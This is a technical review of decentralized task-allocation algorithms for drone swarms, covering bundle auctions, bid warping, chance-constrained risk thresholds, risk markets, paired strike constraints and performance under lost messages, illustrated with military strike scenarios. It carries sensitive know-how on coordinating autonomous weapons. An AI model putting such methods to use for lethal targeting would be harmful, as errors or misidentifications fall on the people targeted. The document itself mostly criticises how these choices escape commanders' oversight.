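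Each drone then finds that the other has outbid it on its first target. It drops that target and also the second, whose bid depended on the first. Johnson and colleagues show that with bids of this pattern, neither drone then calculates that it would win any target, so neither bids. The drones exchange empty lists, start again with the same bids and repeat the cycle forever.

Engineers have several ways to stop the cycle, and in this example each produces a different attack.

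| Repair | What the drones do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never let a drone raise its bid on a task from one round to the next | Neither attacks | 0 |
| Charge fuel for each target as if the drone flew there directly from its start | Each attacks one target | 10 |
| Announce no bid higher than the previous one in the bundle | One attacks both targets and the other stays free | 14.5 |

The first repair comes from the 2009 paper. Once the bids have fallen to zero, they can't recover. The second repair ignores the fact that the targets are next to each other. The third, which Johnson and colleagues call bid warping, lets a drone use its true gain to choose its next task but caps the bid it sends to the others:

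announced bid = min(true gain, last announced bid in the bundle)

Both drones would announce 5 for each target. Ties go to the drone with the lower identification number, so one drone wins both targets and the other remains in reserve. This is the best allocation under the formula, and Johnson and colleagues prove that bid warping always leads to agreement. An engineer would choose between the repairs to make the software settle on an allocation, but that choice would also determine whether the group attacks, with how many drones, and which one takes the risk. *PBW-CBBA* (2026) proposes another variant of bid warping for the same kind of score.

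When tasks affect one another, drones that fill their bundles all at once can also miss valuable swaps, because adding an unassigned task usually gains more than taking over a task from another drone. To avoid this, *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) proposes that the group accept only one bid at a time.

Allowing only one owner per task can spread agents across more tasks. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (Perone and Hays, 2026) adapts CBBA for satellites that keep track of nearby objects. It forbids satellites to share a target because otherwise they might all look at the few objects with the most uncertain positions.

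But single ownership can leave possible observations unused. Niziolek and colleagues simulated 108 satellites tracking moving targets. Teams of satellites bid for targets using bid warping, with one team per target. The total score stayed within 1% of a central scheduler's, but the satellites used only about 25% of the possible observations, compared with about 50% under the central scheduler. Niziolek and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to single ownership.

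Tracking declined much more than the score. With the data processing decentralized in both cases, the group tracked 35% of the targets to within 5 kilometres when a central scheduler assigned the observations, and 19% when the auction did. Good tracking depended on two satellites seeing a target at the same time, but observations counted toward the score whether or not they coincided. This is the clearest evidence from these studies that an allocation can score almost perfectly and still produce poor results.

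### Agreement without a shared picture

Drones can run CBBA successfully even if they disagree about where or what the targets are. In some earlier methods, the drones first agreed on the situation and then each calculated the same plan. Sao and colleagues note that reaching such agreement takes a lot of time and data. Brunet explains that the consensus-based algorithms instead have the drones agree on the assignment. Choi and colleagues show that this assignment is free of conflicts even if the drones' situational awareness differs, though it is no longer guaranteed to achieve at least half the best possible score.

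This makes the group more robust, but it can also hide a serious disagreement. Suppose the second drone in the first example has identified the vehicle at kilometre 9 as a missile launcher and bids 5.4. The first drone has a better photograph and has identified the vehicle as a civilian truck, so it doesn't bid. When the drones exchange lists, the first has no bid of its own to set against the 5.4, so it records the second as the winner. Both drones now hold the same list, and the second flies to attack the vehicle.

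The first drone cannot communicate its uncertainty about the target to the second, because a bid has no way to express it. Not bidding only signals that the drone is not seeking the task. An auction that compares bids alone therefore assigns a target to whichever drone assesses it most favourably.

A designer could add a rule that lets any drone remove a target from everyone's list, but one faulty sensor could then stop an attack on a real launcher. Requiring two drones to agree before an attack instead would take more time. A commander would normally decide how much evidence an attack needs and which report to believe, but CBBA by itself accepts a single drone's report. An operator who sees that the allocation has settled therefore cannot assume that the drones agree on what they are about to hit.

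### Grouped bidding

In the grouped bidding that Rodriguez and colleagues tested against CBBA, robots shorten their routes by bidding on whole groups of tasks:

1. Before the auction, each robot links every task to its nearest neighbour and cuts some of the links until the tasks form separate chains. All the robots have the same task list, so they all arrive at the same chains without communicating.
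2. In each round, a robot may propose one change. It can claim a free chain or part of one, or take over all or part of another robot's chain. Its bid is mainly the distance from the end of its route to the point where it would join the chain.
3. When proposals conflict, the robots accept the one whose complete set of routes has the lowest cost.

Because the method uses only distance, it settles several questions that would matter in a strike. A robot normally enters a free chain of tasks at the nearer end, so the order of the tasks depends on where the robot comes from. A commander who needed a radar destroyed before the launcher beside it could not specify that order. Neighbouring targets also tend to go to a single drone, so if the enemy shot it down on the way, they would all have to wait for a new allocation.

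Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the chains do not account for where the robots start and that the method assumes identical robots. They tested it only with every robot in contact with every other, so its high scores are weak evidence of how it would perform with the patchy communications that CBBA was designed for.

### Learned bidding

Other researchers have kept CBBA's exchange of lists but replaced the formula behind the bids with a neural network. An early paper, *Towards Learning based Distributed Task Allocation Approach for Multi Robots System*, uses a neural network to build the bundles. In a 2026 paper, Rodriguez and colleagues train a network to produce the bids. At the start of each round, a robot gives the network information such as the distance to each task from its position and route, and the network returns a bid for every task. The robot adds to its bundle the tasks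 with the highest bids that beat the current winning bids, and the group settles conflicts as in CBBA.

The network learns by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The training set had 1,000 random maps, each with five robots and 10 to 20 tasks, and an exact solver supplied the best allocation for each map. The reward in each round was

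r = w_D r_D + w_C r_C + w_A r_A

where r_D measures the improvement in travel distance, r_C the improvement in the share of tasks covered, and r_A the improvement in agreement with the best allocation. The three w terms are weights.

People still choose these weights, although nobody writes the bidding formula by hand. Rodriguez and colleagues don't give the weights they used, and they also chose to minimise total travel. The network treats all tasks as equally important because it receives no target values, which they suggest adding later. Human judgement therefore shapes the allocation during training, long before a commander knows what the mission is.

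Rodriguez and colleagues tested the trained networks on 1,000 new maps for each of four team sizes. The two that learned successfully had different strengths:

| | Additive network | Network with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Routes compared with the shortest possible | About 90% of optimal for 5 robots, 87% for 20 | About 5% better than CBBA for 5 robots, almost equal to it for 20 |
| Failures to agree | 95 of 1,000 maps for 5 robots, 7 of 1,000 for 20 | None |
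| Rounds needed in slower runs | Up to 21 | 11 to 13 |
| Can a person see how each input affects the bid? | Yes | Not directly |

The additive network's figures for route quality exclude the maps on which the robots failed to agree. They can fail to agree because the learned bids may not have diminishing gains, so neither of CBBA's guarantees necessarily applies. With five robots, the additive network, whose bids a person can inspect, left the group without an agreed allocation in almost one case in ten. The more dependable network is much harder to explain to an officer who wants to know why a particular drone got a task.

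Learned bidding also makes priorities harder to change during a mission. An operator using the hand-written score could make the drones favour distant, valuable targets by raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.95, provided the new number reached every drone. With a network like this one, engineers would have to add target values to its inputs, change the reward and retrain it.

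## Chance-constrained allocation: how accepted risk is divided among drones

In the consensus-based bundle algorithm, a drone's bid treats its speed and the duration of each task as certain. In practice, one task that overruns can make the drone late for every later task. *Distributed Chance-Constrained Task Allocation for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams* (Ponda, Johnson and How, 2012) added a risk threshold to the algorithm, ε, which is the allowed probability of scoring less than planned. Someone sets ε for the whole mission, and a formula then gives the risk each drone should accept when it bids.

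### Three ways to compare uncertain plans

Suppose a drone can fly one of three routes past a set of targets, and a delay would lower its score on two of them.

| Route | Normal score | Score if delayed | Chance of delay | Average score | Worst score | Score reached with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 30 | 5 | 10% | 27.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Medium | 24 | 10 | 4% | 23.4 | 10 | 24 |
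| Short | 15 | 15 | 0% | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A planner that maximises the average score picks the long route, and one that maximises the worst score picks the short one. A chance-constrained planner looks for the highest score y that some plan can promise, subject to

P(total score ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε

With ε at 5%, the method picks the medium route, and the promised value is 24. It would pick the short route if ε were below 4% and the long one if ε were 10% or more. When ε is zero, the method is the same as planning for the worst case, which Ponda and colleagues consider too conservative for most missions.

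Maximising the average score is also different from planning with average inputs. If a task has to finish within 12 minutes and is equally likely to take 5 or 15, a planner that uses the average of 10 predicts the full score, but the drone will earn it only half the time.

### What epsilon measures

The mission risk ε does not measure the chance of losing a drone. In the simulations by Ponda and colleagues, only flying speeds and task durations are uncertain. A munition that is certain to destroy both its target and itself therefore carries no risk by this measure. An unarmed drone far from any enemy carries a lot if its schedule is tight.

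The threshold also does not account for how bad a shortfall would be. If a delay on the medium route meant a score of −100 instead of 10, the planner would still choose that route at an ε of 5%, because the chance of a delay is only 4%. A commander who accepts ε has agreed to a maximum probability that the plan falls short, but still needs to ask how far short it could fall.

Another ambiguity is whether the risk limit applies to each situation or to the average over all of them. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, study software that proposes air strikes under constraints such as the survival of crewed aircraft. In their example, a cautious plan never violates a constraint in situation A but violates one 10% of the time in situation B. If the two situations are equally likely, the average is 5%, so the plan meets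 a 5% limit on the average and is acceptable in both. If the 5% limit applies to each situation, the planner must defer the decision in B, and the average reward falls from 0.80 to 0.55.

Bagci and colleagues tested learned planners on five scenarios in a commercial wargame. A planner trained to limit the average violation rate across scenarios could meet its target and still break the limits at almost four times the allowed rate in one of them. Only their own method, which accepts only plans that pass a separate risk model's check, kept the estimated rate within 5% in every scenario. They also describe a less obvious failure, in which software always recommends standing down and so never breaks the limits. This can happen because showing with 95% confidence that a plan breaks the limits at most 5% of the time takes at least 59 trials without a violation, and software that avoids risky options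 may never run that many.

### Bidding at a percentile

In the method of Ponda and colleagues, each drone i has its own risk threshold, εᵢ. To bid on a task, it does the following:

1. It draws many random sets of speeds and task durations from the distributions it has been given.
2. For each set, it calculates what its path would score with the new task in it.
3. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at the allowed percentile. With 1,000 draws and a threshold of 5%, this is the 50th lowest.
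4. It bids the amount by which the task raises that score.

Suppose a drone can take only one of two tasks. The first is certain to score 6, while the second has an 80% chance of scoring 10 and otherwise scores nothing. With a threshold of 5%, the drone values the second task at zero and takes the first. With a threshold of 21%, it values the second at 10 and takes that instead. The drone's threshold therefore helps determine which targets the group pursues, but the mission's commander sets only ε.

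### Turning the mission's risk into each drone's risk

Ponda and colleagues give all the drones the same threshold. Using Φ for the cumulative probability of the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, their formula is equivalent to

εᵢ = Φ(C × Φ⁻¹(ε)), where C = √(Σσᵢ²) / Σσᵢ

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of drone i's score. For N identical drones, C is 1/√N. For a mission risk of 5%, Φ⁻¹(ε) is −1.645. With four drones, C is 0.5, so each drone's threshold is Φ(−0.82), or about 21%. With 16 drones, the threshold is Φ(−0.41), or about 34%.

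These figures are consistent with a limit of 5%, although they look alarming next to it. Suppose each drone's score averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20.

| Drones | Threshold for each drone | Score each drone promises | Total promised | Chance that the group falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 67.1 | 67 | 5% |
| 4 | 21% | 83.6 | 334 | 5% |
| 16 | 34% | 91.8 | 1,468 | 5% |

One drone's good luck usually offsets another's bad luck, so the total score varies less, relative to its size, than each drone's score does. If four drones each used a 5% threshold, the promised total would be only 268, and the group would fall short of it about once in 2,000 missions. A commander who had accepted a 5% risk would get a much more cautious plan than that risk requires.

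Every bid therefore depends on the size of the group. If a group of 16 shrinks to four and the remaining drones keep their threshold of 34%, the chance that they fall short of their promised total rises from 5% to 21%.

### Where the formula can fail

The formula assumes that each drone's score and the group's total both follow Gaussian distributions. The assumption is usually safer for the total, because sums of several independent scores tend towards that shape. In the doctoral thesis *Robust Distributed Planning Strategies for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams*, Ponda (2012) notes that a single drone's score is often lopsided, since arriving early earns nothing extra and arriving late loses points. The thesis includes an alternative formula based on an exponential distribution. With a mission risk of 5%, it gives each drone a threshold of about 16% in a group of four and about 24% in a group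 of 16.

The formula can be badly wrong when tasks are all-or-nothing. If each of four drones used its 21% threshold to choose a task that scores 10 points with 80% probability, the group's planned score would be 40 points. The group would reach that score only if all four drones succeeded, which has a probability of 41%, so the real mission risk would be 59%. The drones in the simulations had about ten tasks each, which averages out the all-or-nothing results, but one-way attack drones would have only one each.

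The formula also assumes that the drones' errors are independent. If the same headwind slows every drone equally, the mission risk is 21% instead of 5% for four drones, and 34% for 16. Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 between each pair raises the risk to about 12% for four drones and 24% for 16. Ponda lists wind, magnetic variations and poor visibility as shared causes but leaves the problem open, because exchanging all the random draws would take too much communication. Jamming and a wrong intelligence estimate would also affect every drone at once, and neither is rare in war.

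### Simulations and mixed teams

Ponda and colleagues simulated one drone with 10 tasks and six drones with 60. Some tasks offered high rewards but were unpredictable, and others were safer but worth less. The chance-constrained planner guaranteed higher scores than both the ordinary algorithm and the worst-case version at almost every level of risk, and matched the worst-case version at zero risk. The ordinary algorithm, which used average values, planned too many tasks for each path. With six drones, the group did about as well as a central planner that added tasks one at a time.

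The six drones included fast, unpredictable ones and slower, more reliable ones. The researchers set C to √(2/6), or 0.58, which gives each drone a threshold of 17% for a mission risk of 5%. Six identical drones would each have had a threshold of 25%. The formula gives 0.58 when half the drones are perfectly predictable. These drones were not, so the value is a rough allowance for a mixed team. The thesis suggests that drones could simply agree on a number between 1/√N and 1 that roughly describes how mixed they are. For six drones, that choice can put each drone's threshold anywhere from 5% to 25% while the commander's ε stays the same.

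Ponda, Johnson and How (2013), in *Risk allocation strategies for distributed chance-constrained task allocation*, reported better results from strategies that use knowledge of how the drones' scores are distributed. The thesis compares several for mixed teams. Suppose three unpredictable drones have a standard deviation of 30 and three reliable ones have 10. With a mission risk of 5%, both of these divisions satisfy the formula:

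| Strategy | Threshold for unpredictable drones | Threshold for reliable drones |
|---|---|---|
| Split the group's safety margin equally between the two types | 31% | 7% |
| Split the margin in proportion to standard deviation | 23% | 23% |

In the thesis's simulations, strategies with equal thresholds did clearly better. With unequal thresholds, some drones made overly aggressive plans and others overly cautious ones. This is evidence against the seemingly sensible arrangement of having reliable drones take less risk and erratic ones take more, though it comes from one kind of simulated mission. A commander can't tell from the mission risk alone whether the software uses equal or unequal thresholds.

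### Buying and selling risk

Drones can also divide risk by trading it. Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, limit the probability that any vehicle in the group fails. Their example is a water tanker and a reconnaissance aircraft fighting a forest fire, where losing either one means failure. Both work better at low altitude, but flying low helps the tanker more, so it should get most of the permitted risk.

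The vehicles find the division through a market:

1. An operator sets the total risk, such as 0.1%.
2. The software announces a price for risk, and each vehicle calculates how much it would buy. More risk lowers its operating cost, but it has to pay for it.
3. If the vehicles want more than the total, the price rises. If they want less, it falls.
4. When demand equals supply, each vehicle plans its route within the risk it has bought.

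Suppose each vehicle can finish its job faster by accepting more risk. With a risk of r percentage points, the tanker needs 0.16/r minutes and the reconnaissance aircraft 0.01/r minutes. At a price of 16 minutes per percentage point, they request 0.1 and 0.025 points, which together exceed the group's limit of 0.1. At a price of 25, they request 0.08 and 0.02, which add up to the limit. Their jobs then take 2.5 minutes in total, compared with 3.4 with an equal split of the risk. Ono and Williams prove that such a market minimises the group's total cost when each vehicle gains less and less from extra risk.

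A risk price of 25 means that allowing another hundredth of a percentage point of failure risk would save about 15 seconds, and an officer could judge whether the time saved is worth the added risk. But the market assigns risk to whichever vehicle saves the most by taking it, even if that vehicle is much harder to replace. This makes sense when losing any vehicle ruins the mission, as in the fire example, but much less sense for a force that expects to lose its cheaper drones.

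Ono and Williams add up the vehicles' risks, so four identical drones sharing 5% would get 1.25% each, rather than the 21% each allowed by a limit on the team's total score. Their limit is stricter because it covers the chance that any drone crashes, and one drone's good luck can make up for another's low score but can't undo a crash. Adding the risks also gives a safe upper limit on the team's risk whether or not the drones' errors are shared, though it makes the plan somewhat more cautious than necessary.

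### Putting a drone's survival into the plan

Planners that account for losses need to represent them separately from ε. *The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem* (2016) maximises the expected number of places visited while keeping each robot's probability of survival at or above a set minimum. If that minimum is 90%, a plan for 16 drones may lose up to 1.6 on average. *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment* (2024) describes a harsher alternative, in which the planner assumes that an enemy will take out a fixed number of robots in the most damaging way. Someone then has to decide how many losses to plan for.

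Such methods need estimates of danger. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2026) assumes an accurate map that gives the probability of losing a vehicle in each grid square. Apart from the home base, the lowest probability on its example map is 0.1%. A route through 100 such squares would still carry a 9.5% chance of loss, so a small error in the map can matter a great deal on a long flight.

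*PRoID* (2026) also puts survival directly into a robot's score. It covers exploring robots that must carry their data back to base. To choose between returning at once and exploring further, a robot multiplies the expected rate of delivering information under each option by its chance of surviving long enough to deliver. Survival counts here only because the data would be lost with the robot.

Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, decide which robot should take a risk for another. Each robot i has a value λᵢ, and its own score is

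uᵢ = information gained − penalty for overlapping with others − λᵢ × summed probability of failure

It then adds the other robots' scores to its own, multiplying robot j's score by λⱼ/λᵢ. A robot worth 1 multiplies the score of a robot worth 5 by 5, so it will sacrifice up to 5 points of its own to raise that teammate's score by 1. The robot worth 5 will sacrifice at most 0.2 points to raise the other's score by 1. The idea comes from Hamilton's rule in biology, which describes when an animal should accept a loss to help a relative.

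Butler and colleagues take the values as given and show that the robots' choices together raise the sum of λᵢuᵢ. Because uᵢ already contains λᵢ in its risk term, the group's objective weights each robot's danger by the square of its value. A staff officer who entered 5 to mean "five times as valuable" would make the group weight danger to that robot 25 times as heavily as danger to a robot worth 1. In simulations, the method shifted risk according to value while covering the map about as well, and the researchers also ran it on small wheeled robots.

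Changing such priorities may also have little effect. *UC-PSRO* (2026) feeds five weights, called the "Commander's Intent", into a neural network that controls a simulated swarm. Changing the weights measurably changed the untrained network's outputs, but did not yet make a strong difference to relevant behaviour once the network was trained. On average, between 84% and 90% of the swarm survived under every method tested. An operator could adjust the weights in such a system and wrongly believe that the swarm had become more careful.

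### Gambling when safe options fall short

The methods described so far fix an attitude to risk in advance. *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures* (Rudolph, Chernova and Ravichandar, 2021) lets it depend on what the task requires. The idea comes from studies of foraging animals, which prefer a steady food supply if it is enough to live on and a riskier one if it isn't.

Suppose two teams can each deliver nine units of some capability on average, but the first is more predictable, with a standard deviation of 1 compared with 3 for the second.

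| Units required | Chance that the predictable team succeeds | Chance that the unpredictable team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84% | 63% |
| 10 | 16% | 37% |

An allocator that maximises the chance of meeting the requirement sends the predictable team when the task needs eight units and the unpredictable one when it needs ten. A planner that always avoids variation would send the predictable team both times, more than halving its chance of success when the task needs ten.

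This gamble is right only if falling short of the requirement is worthless. If nine units would have done nearly as well as ten, the group gives up a dependable result for little gain. Whoever sets the requirement therefore also decides when the group gambles, and may well have rounded the number up to be safe.

Rudolph and colleagues maximise the success probability of whichever task is least likely to succeed, because they want to avoid favouring some tasks unintentionally. But this treats every task as equally important, so a minor task with poor prospects can draw robots away from a vital one.

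The adaptive method beat the alternatives in 100 random problems and in a simulated emergency with a fire to put out and debris to clear. The emergency is weak evidence for taking risks, because the adaptive method won there by building in a margin. Its allocation exceeded both requirements by two units on average, while the risk-averse allocation met them exactly. A cautious planner with a better formula could also have built in a margin.

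### Attacks that need two drones

When one drone has to measure a target's position while another strikes it, each depends on the other's success. If each independently has a 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that both do is only 81%, but neither drone's bid would show this. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* argues that Ponda's sampling method cannot hedge against such dependencies in advance.

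Another, more basic problem is that one of the two drones has to bid first. In *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions* (2011), Whitten, Choi and colleagues extended the bundle algorithm with two bidding strategies.

Under optimistic bidding, a drone may take a task before another drone has taken the partner task. If the partner task stays open for a set number of rounds, the drone gives up its own task and uses one of its fixed number of attempts. After its last attempt, it can bid only if another drone has already taken the partner task. With a limit of five rounds and three attempts, a strike drone could hold a target for a total of about 15 rounds without a partner.

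Under pessimistic bidding, a drone waits to bid on a task until other drones have taken every task that it depends on. The software chooses the strategy based on the type of dependency. Strike and measurement depend on each other, so both use optimistic bidding. Otherwise, each drone would wait forever for the other. Damage assessment depends on the strike but not the reverse, so the assessing drone waits.

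The commitment is provisional and exists only within the auction, so a failed attempt mostly wastes messages and time. But the limits still influence what the group attacks. Whitten and colleagues warn that short limits discourage drones from bidding on joint tasks, while long ones slow the group's agreement. An engineer who shortened the limits to get a faster answer could get fewer joint attacks and more solo work without changing any target's value.

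In their simulation, 16 drones faced up to 30 objects, half of them confirmed as hostile. A strike was worth up to 100 points, damage assessment 50, and observing a hostile target 10. The ordinary bundle algorithm's score levelled off beyond about ten objects, while the new version's kept rising. Both assigned roughly the same number of tasks, but drones could not carry out many of the ordinary algorithm's tasks because a partner was missing. The ordinary algorithm had no way to represent partners, so the comparison mainly shows the harm in ignoring partners. The new version needed more messages as the number of tasks grew.

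### Rules of engagement as constraints

Whitten and colleagues say that rules of engagement are the main source of these dependencies and can often be expressed as logical and timing constraints. A rule that no drone may strike unless a second drone measures the target's position becomes a table entry that makes each task depend on the other. Other entries can make one task depend on another without the reverse, or forbid the group to do both. In the simulation, the group can either strike a target or only observe it, and the higher bid determines which.

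A second table stores the timing constraints. The strike drone and its partner must arrive within 20 seconds of each other, and damage assessment must start at least 60 seconds after the end of a 120-second strike. The table stores the last rule as −180. An officer who wanted a two-minute wait instead of one minute would have to know to change the entry to −240. Whitten and colleagues acknowledge that this notation may not be intuitive, and they give worked examples.

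An earlier paper from the same line of research, *Decentralized task allocation for heterogeneous teams with cooperation constraints* (2010), distinguishes a preference for cooperation from a requirement. It builds preferences into the score and enforces requirements by having the group drop tasks for which a drone has no partner. Suppose an attack by two drones scores 100 and an attack by one scores 60. If cooperation is only a preference, a busy group may send one drone and use the other elsewhere. If it is a requirement, the group leaves the target alone until a second drone is free, however valuable the target is. Someone translating a commander's order to "attack in pairs where possible" into software therefore has to know whether the commander meant a preference or a requirement.

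## Allocation when links fail, drones are lost and bids are wrong

The consensus-based bundle algorithm guarantees agreement only while the network stays connected. *Avoid communication outages in decentralized planning* (Ponda, Huber and colleagues, 2010) calls this a key assumption and proposes an extension to prevent outages. But terrain, distance and jamming still break links, and an enemy may shoot drones down. The group then needs rules for how long to keep tasks reserved for a silent drone and how much of the old plan to reopen.

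### Striking twice or not at all

Suppose drones A and B are on one side of a ridge and C and D are on the other, with no radio contact across it. All four know about a launcher. A bids 6, B 4, C 5 and D 3. Each pair holds its own auction, so A and C both win, and the launcher gets two attackers. If contact returns in time, C receives A's higher bid and drops the target.

A stale claim has the opposite effect, keeping drones away from a task that its winner has given up. Suppose all four drones have recorded A as the winner, and A then gives up the launcher because another drone has outbid it on an earlier task in its bundle. If the ridge blocks A's update, C and D still list A's bid of 6. Neither can beat it, so they leave the launcher alone. The time stamps on their lists don't help until a newer message gets through.

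If the enemy shoots A down, A can't withdraw its bids. The other drones have to detect that A has gone silent, delete its claims and bid again for its targets. But A may be silent only because it flew behind a hill, in which case each of its targets will have two attackers.

How long the group should wait depends on what else the drones could do. Suppose the launcher is worth 10 points, each drone has a 0.6 chance of destroying its target, and B could attack a truck worth 5 instead. Attacking the launcher gains B an average of 6 points if A is gone, but only 2.4 if A is still going to strike. Attacking the truck gains 3. B should attack the launcher if the chance that A will still strike is below 83%. If the other target is worth 8, the threshold falls to 33%.

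A simple allocator would replace this calculation with a timer that releases a drone's targets after the drone has been silent for a fixed time. Whoever sets the timer decides whether to risk striking a target twice or not at all. The calculation also omits harms that a commander would consider, such as a second strike hitting people who have come to help the wounded.

### The 2026 benchmark

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* compares six allocation methods in 112,500 simulated missions. In each mission, four identical robots on a 19 × 19 grid must visit ten known targets. The missions run under 25 network conditions. In one, every message arrives. The other 24 combine three kinds of message loss (independent, in bursts, or more frequent as the distance between robots grows) with eight levels of severity.

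A separate test measured whether stationary robots could agree on a complete allocation before setting off. An allocation counted as complete if it included every target exactly once, and as stable if it then stayed the same for a set number of rounds. The robots had up to 500 rounds. The table gives the results of 100 attempts, along with the average total travel in the missions with message loss.

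| Method | How the robots allocate | Complete / stable, no loss | Complete / stable, half of messages lost | Total travel with loss (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBAA | Auction for one task each | Not tested | Not tested | 96.4 |
| ACBBA | Asynchronous bundle algorithm | 100 / 98 | 35 / 9 | 95.7 |
| PI | Compare how much each task adds to a route | 97 / 70 | 18 / 3 | 105.9 |
| HIPC | Predict the team's plan, then check it against others' claims | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 67.0 |
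| DMCHBA | Each solves the whole assignment from what it knows, without bids | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 90.0 |
| DGA | Each improves complete team plans by trial and selection, and shares changes | 100 / 100 | 5 / 4 | 67.2 |

ACBBA and PI often reached a complete allocation but did not keep it, while DGA more often never reached one. Across all the stationary tests, 1,430 of 4,500 attempts ended with targets unassigned or assigned twice.

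DMCHBA's perfect score is weak evidence of robustness, because all the robots started with the same information and the method sends no allocation messages that could get lost. HIPC probably benefited from the shared information too. During a mission, the robots' information diverges. A robot crosses a target off its list when it gets there or receives a report that another robot has, so a lost report can lead to a repeat visit. With the settings for low total travel, DGA averaged 1.15 repeat visits per mission in the conditions with message loss, HIPC 1.28, DMCHBA 1.71 and PI 3.41. A camera drone loses some time on a repeat visit, but a one-way attack drone would be wasted.

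PI had the third-lowest total travel, 62.5 steps, when every message arrived, but the highest on average when some were lost. A staff that chose a method from tests with perfect links could easily pick one that does badly under jamming. Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge (2020), in *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments*, found the same problem in auctions run by an auctioneer, many of which perform similarly with perfect communication but deteriorate in different ways as it gets worse.

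One possible remedy is to change methods in flight. *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Metareasoning for Decentralized Task Allocation* (Carrillo et al., 2021) describes robots that switch from ACBBA to PI when communication becomes poor. In the 2026 benchmark, PI sent about a third fewer messages per step than ACBBA in the conditions with loss, but its routes were longer. If those results carry over, the switch would reduce radio traffic but lengthen the routes.

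No robot is lost in the benchmark, and each mission continues until the robots have visited every target, so the results can't show how often a target would be missed altogether. *Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks* (Rantanen, Mastronarde and colleagues, 2019) does report both duplicate and unassigned tasks in its tests of ACBBA.

In the simulated missions, computing also takes no time. In *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, Lott and Honary (2026) made robots wait for their own calculations while new targets kept appearing. With ACBBA, 59 of 750 missions stalled and never finished, whereas all 750 finished when computing was instantaneous.

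### How far ahead drones should claim tasks

The number of tasks a drone may claim in advance also affects how well a group copes with lost messages. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026) varied this limit from 1 to 12 in missions with ten targets. With perfect links, raising the limit from 1 to 12 reduced ACBBA's total travel by 19% but lengthened the longest route by 46% because fewer robots did more of the work.

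When a quarter of the messages were lost, the bundle limit that gave the lowest total travel fell from 12 to 2 for both ACBBA and PI. With a limit of 12, ACBBA robots travelled 14% farther in total than with a limit of 2, and their longest route was 30% longer, probably because longer bundles leave more stale claims when messages go missing. HIPC still had its lowest total travel with long bundles.

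A commander who expects jamming would therefore have good reason to choose a low limit for ACBBA before take-off.

### Acting without waiting for everyone

In the basic bundle algorithm, the drones exchange lists in synchronized rounds. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) explains why this is hard in practice. If a shared clock sets the rounds, drones sit idle when the rounds are too long, and slower drones miss them when they are too short. Waiting for every drone to reply fails when one drops out.

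In asynchronous bundle allocation, each drone builds its bundle and processes messages on its own schedule. Every bid carries a time stamp. If a winning drone receives a message that conflicts with its claim, it can renew the stamp to confirm its bid. Drones can join or leave the network, and operators can add or delete tasks, while allocation is under way.

Johnson and colleagues tested this with eight drones and 35 tasks. The drones settled on an allocation after 956 messages, most of them sent in the first tenth of a second. When a new task appeared every 0.2 seconds, the group needed about 50 messages to assign it. When one appeared every 0.05 seconds, the drones sent messages almost constantly, even though most drones' plans had stopped changing.

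Each drone therefore decides for itself when its plan is settled, treating it as agreed once it has received no relevant information for a set time. This works well on a good network, but jamming also stops messages from arriving. A drone could then begin an attack because it has received no objection, even though another drone had sent a higher bid.

The same method also lets one drone drop its entire bundle and build a new one while the others keep theirs, which is much faster than replanning for the whole group. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a new task that appears near a remote drone. Because the software can abandon a drone's part of the plan without anyone's approval, a drone on its way to a radar might turn aside for a truck. A commander would want to know what triggers such a change.

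### How much of the plan a new task may reopen

Suppose every drone near a new launcher already has as many tasks as its bundle limit allows. If the group can't reopen earlier assignments, the launcher goes to a distant drone with room in its bundle. If the launcher has a value of 10 and the time discount is 0.9 per minute, a drone one minute away would score 9 and a drone 15 minutes away only 2.1. But reopening every assignment could force the group to renegotiate its whole plan to add one target.

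In *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation* (2019), Buckman, How and Choi propose reopening only the assignments with the lowest bids. They ran 100 simulations with eight drones and 80 tasks, adding eight new tasks one at a time.

| Earlier assignments reopened | Worst-case number of rounds grows with | Score compared with reopening everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | Network diameter | Lower |
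| 24 with the lowest bids in the team | 24 × network diameter | Closer, though it varied between runs |
| All | Number of tasks × network diameter | The baseline |

The drones have to reopen the lowest bids because reopening a high one would undermine the later bids that depended on it, and the group might never agree. Buckman and colleagues also tried having each drone release its own three lowest bids. This was faster on average than reopening everything, but some runs took just as long.

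They also show how to calculate the number of assignments to reopen from the response time that the team wants:

assignments reopened = response time / (network diameter × time per round)

If a commander wants an answer within 6 seconds, each round takes 0.25 seconds and the diameter is 2, the group can reopen 12 assignments. If the drones spread out and the diameter rises to 4, it can reopen only 6. A commander can easily understand a response time but would need to be told that it also limits how much of the plan can change.

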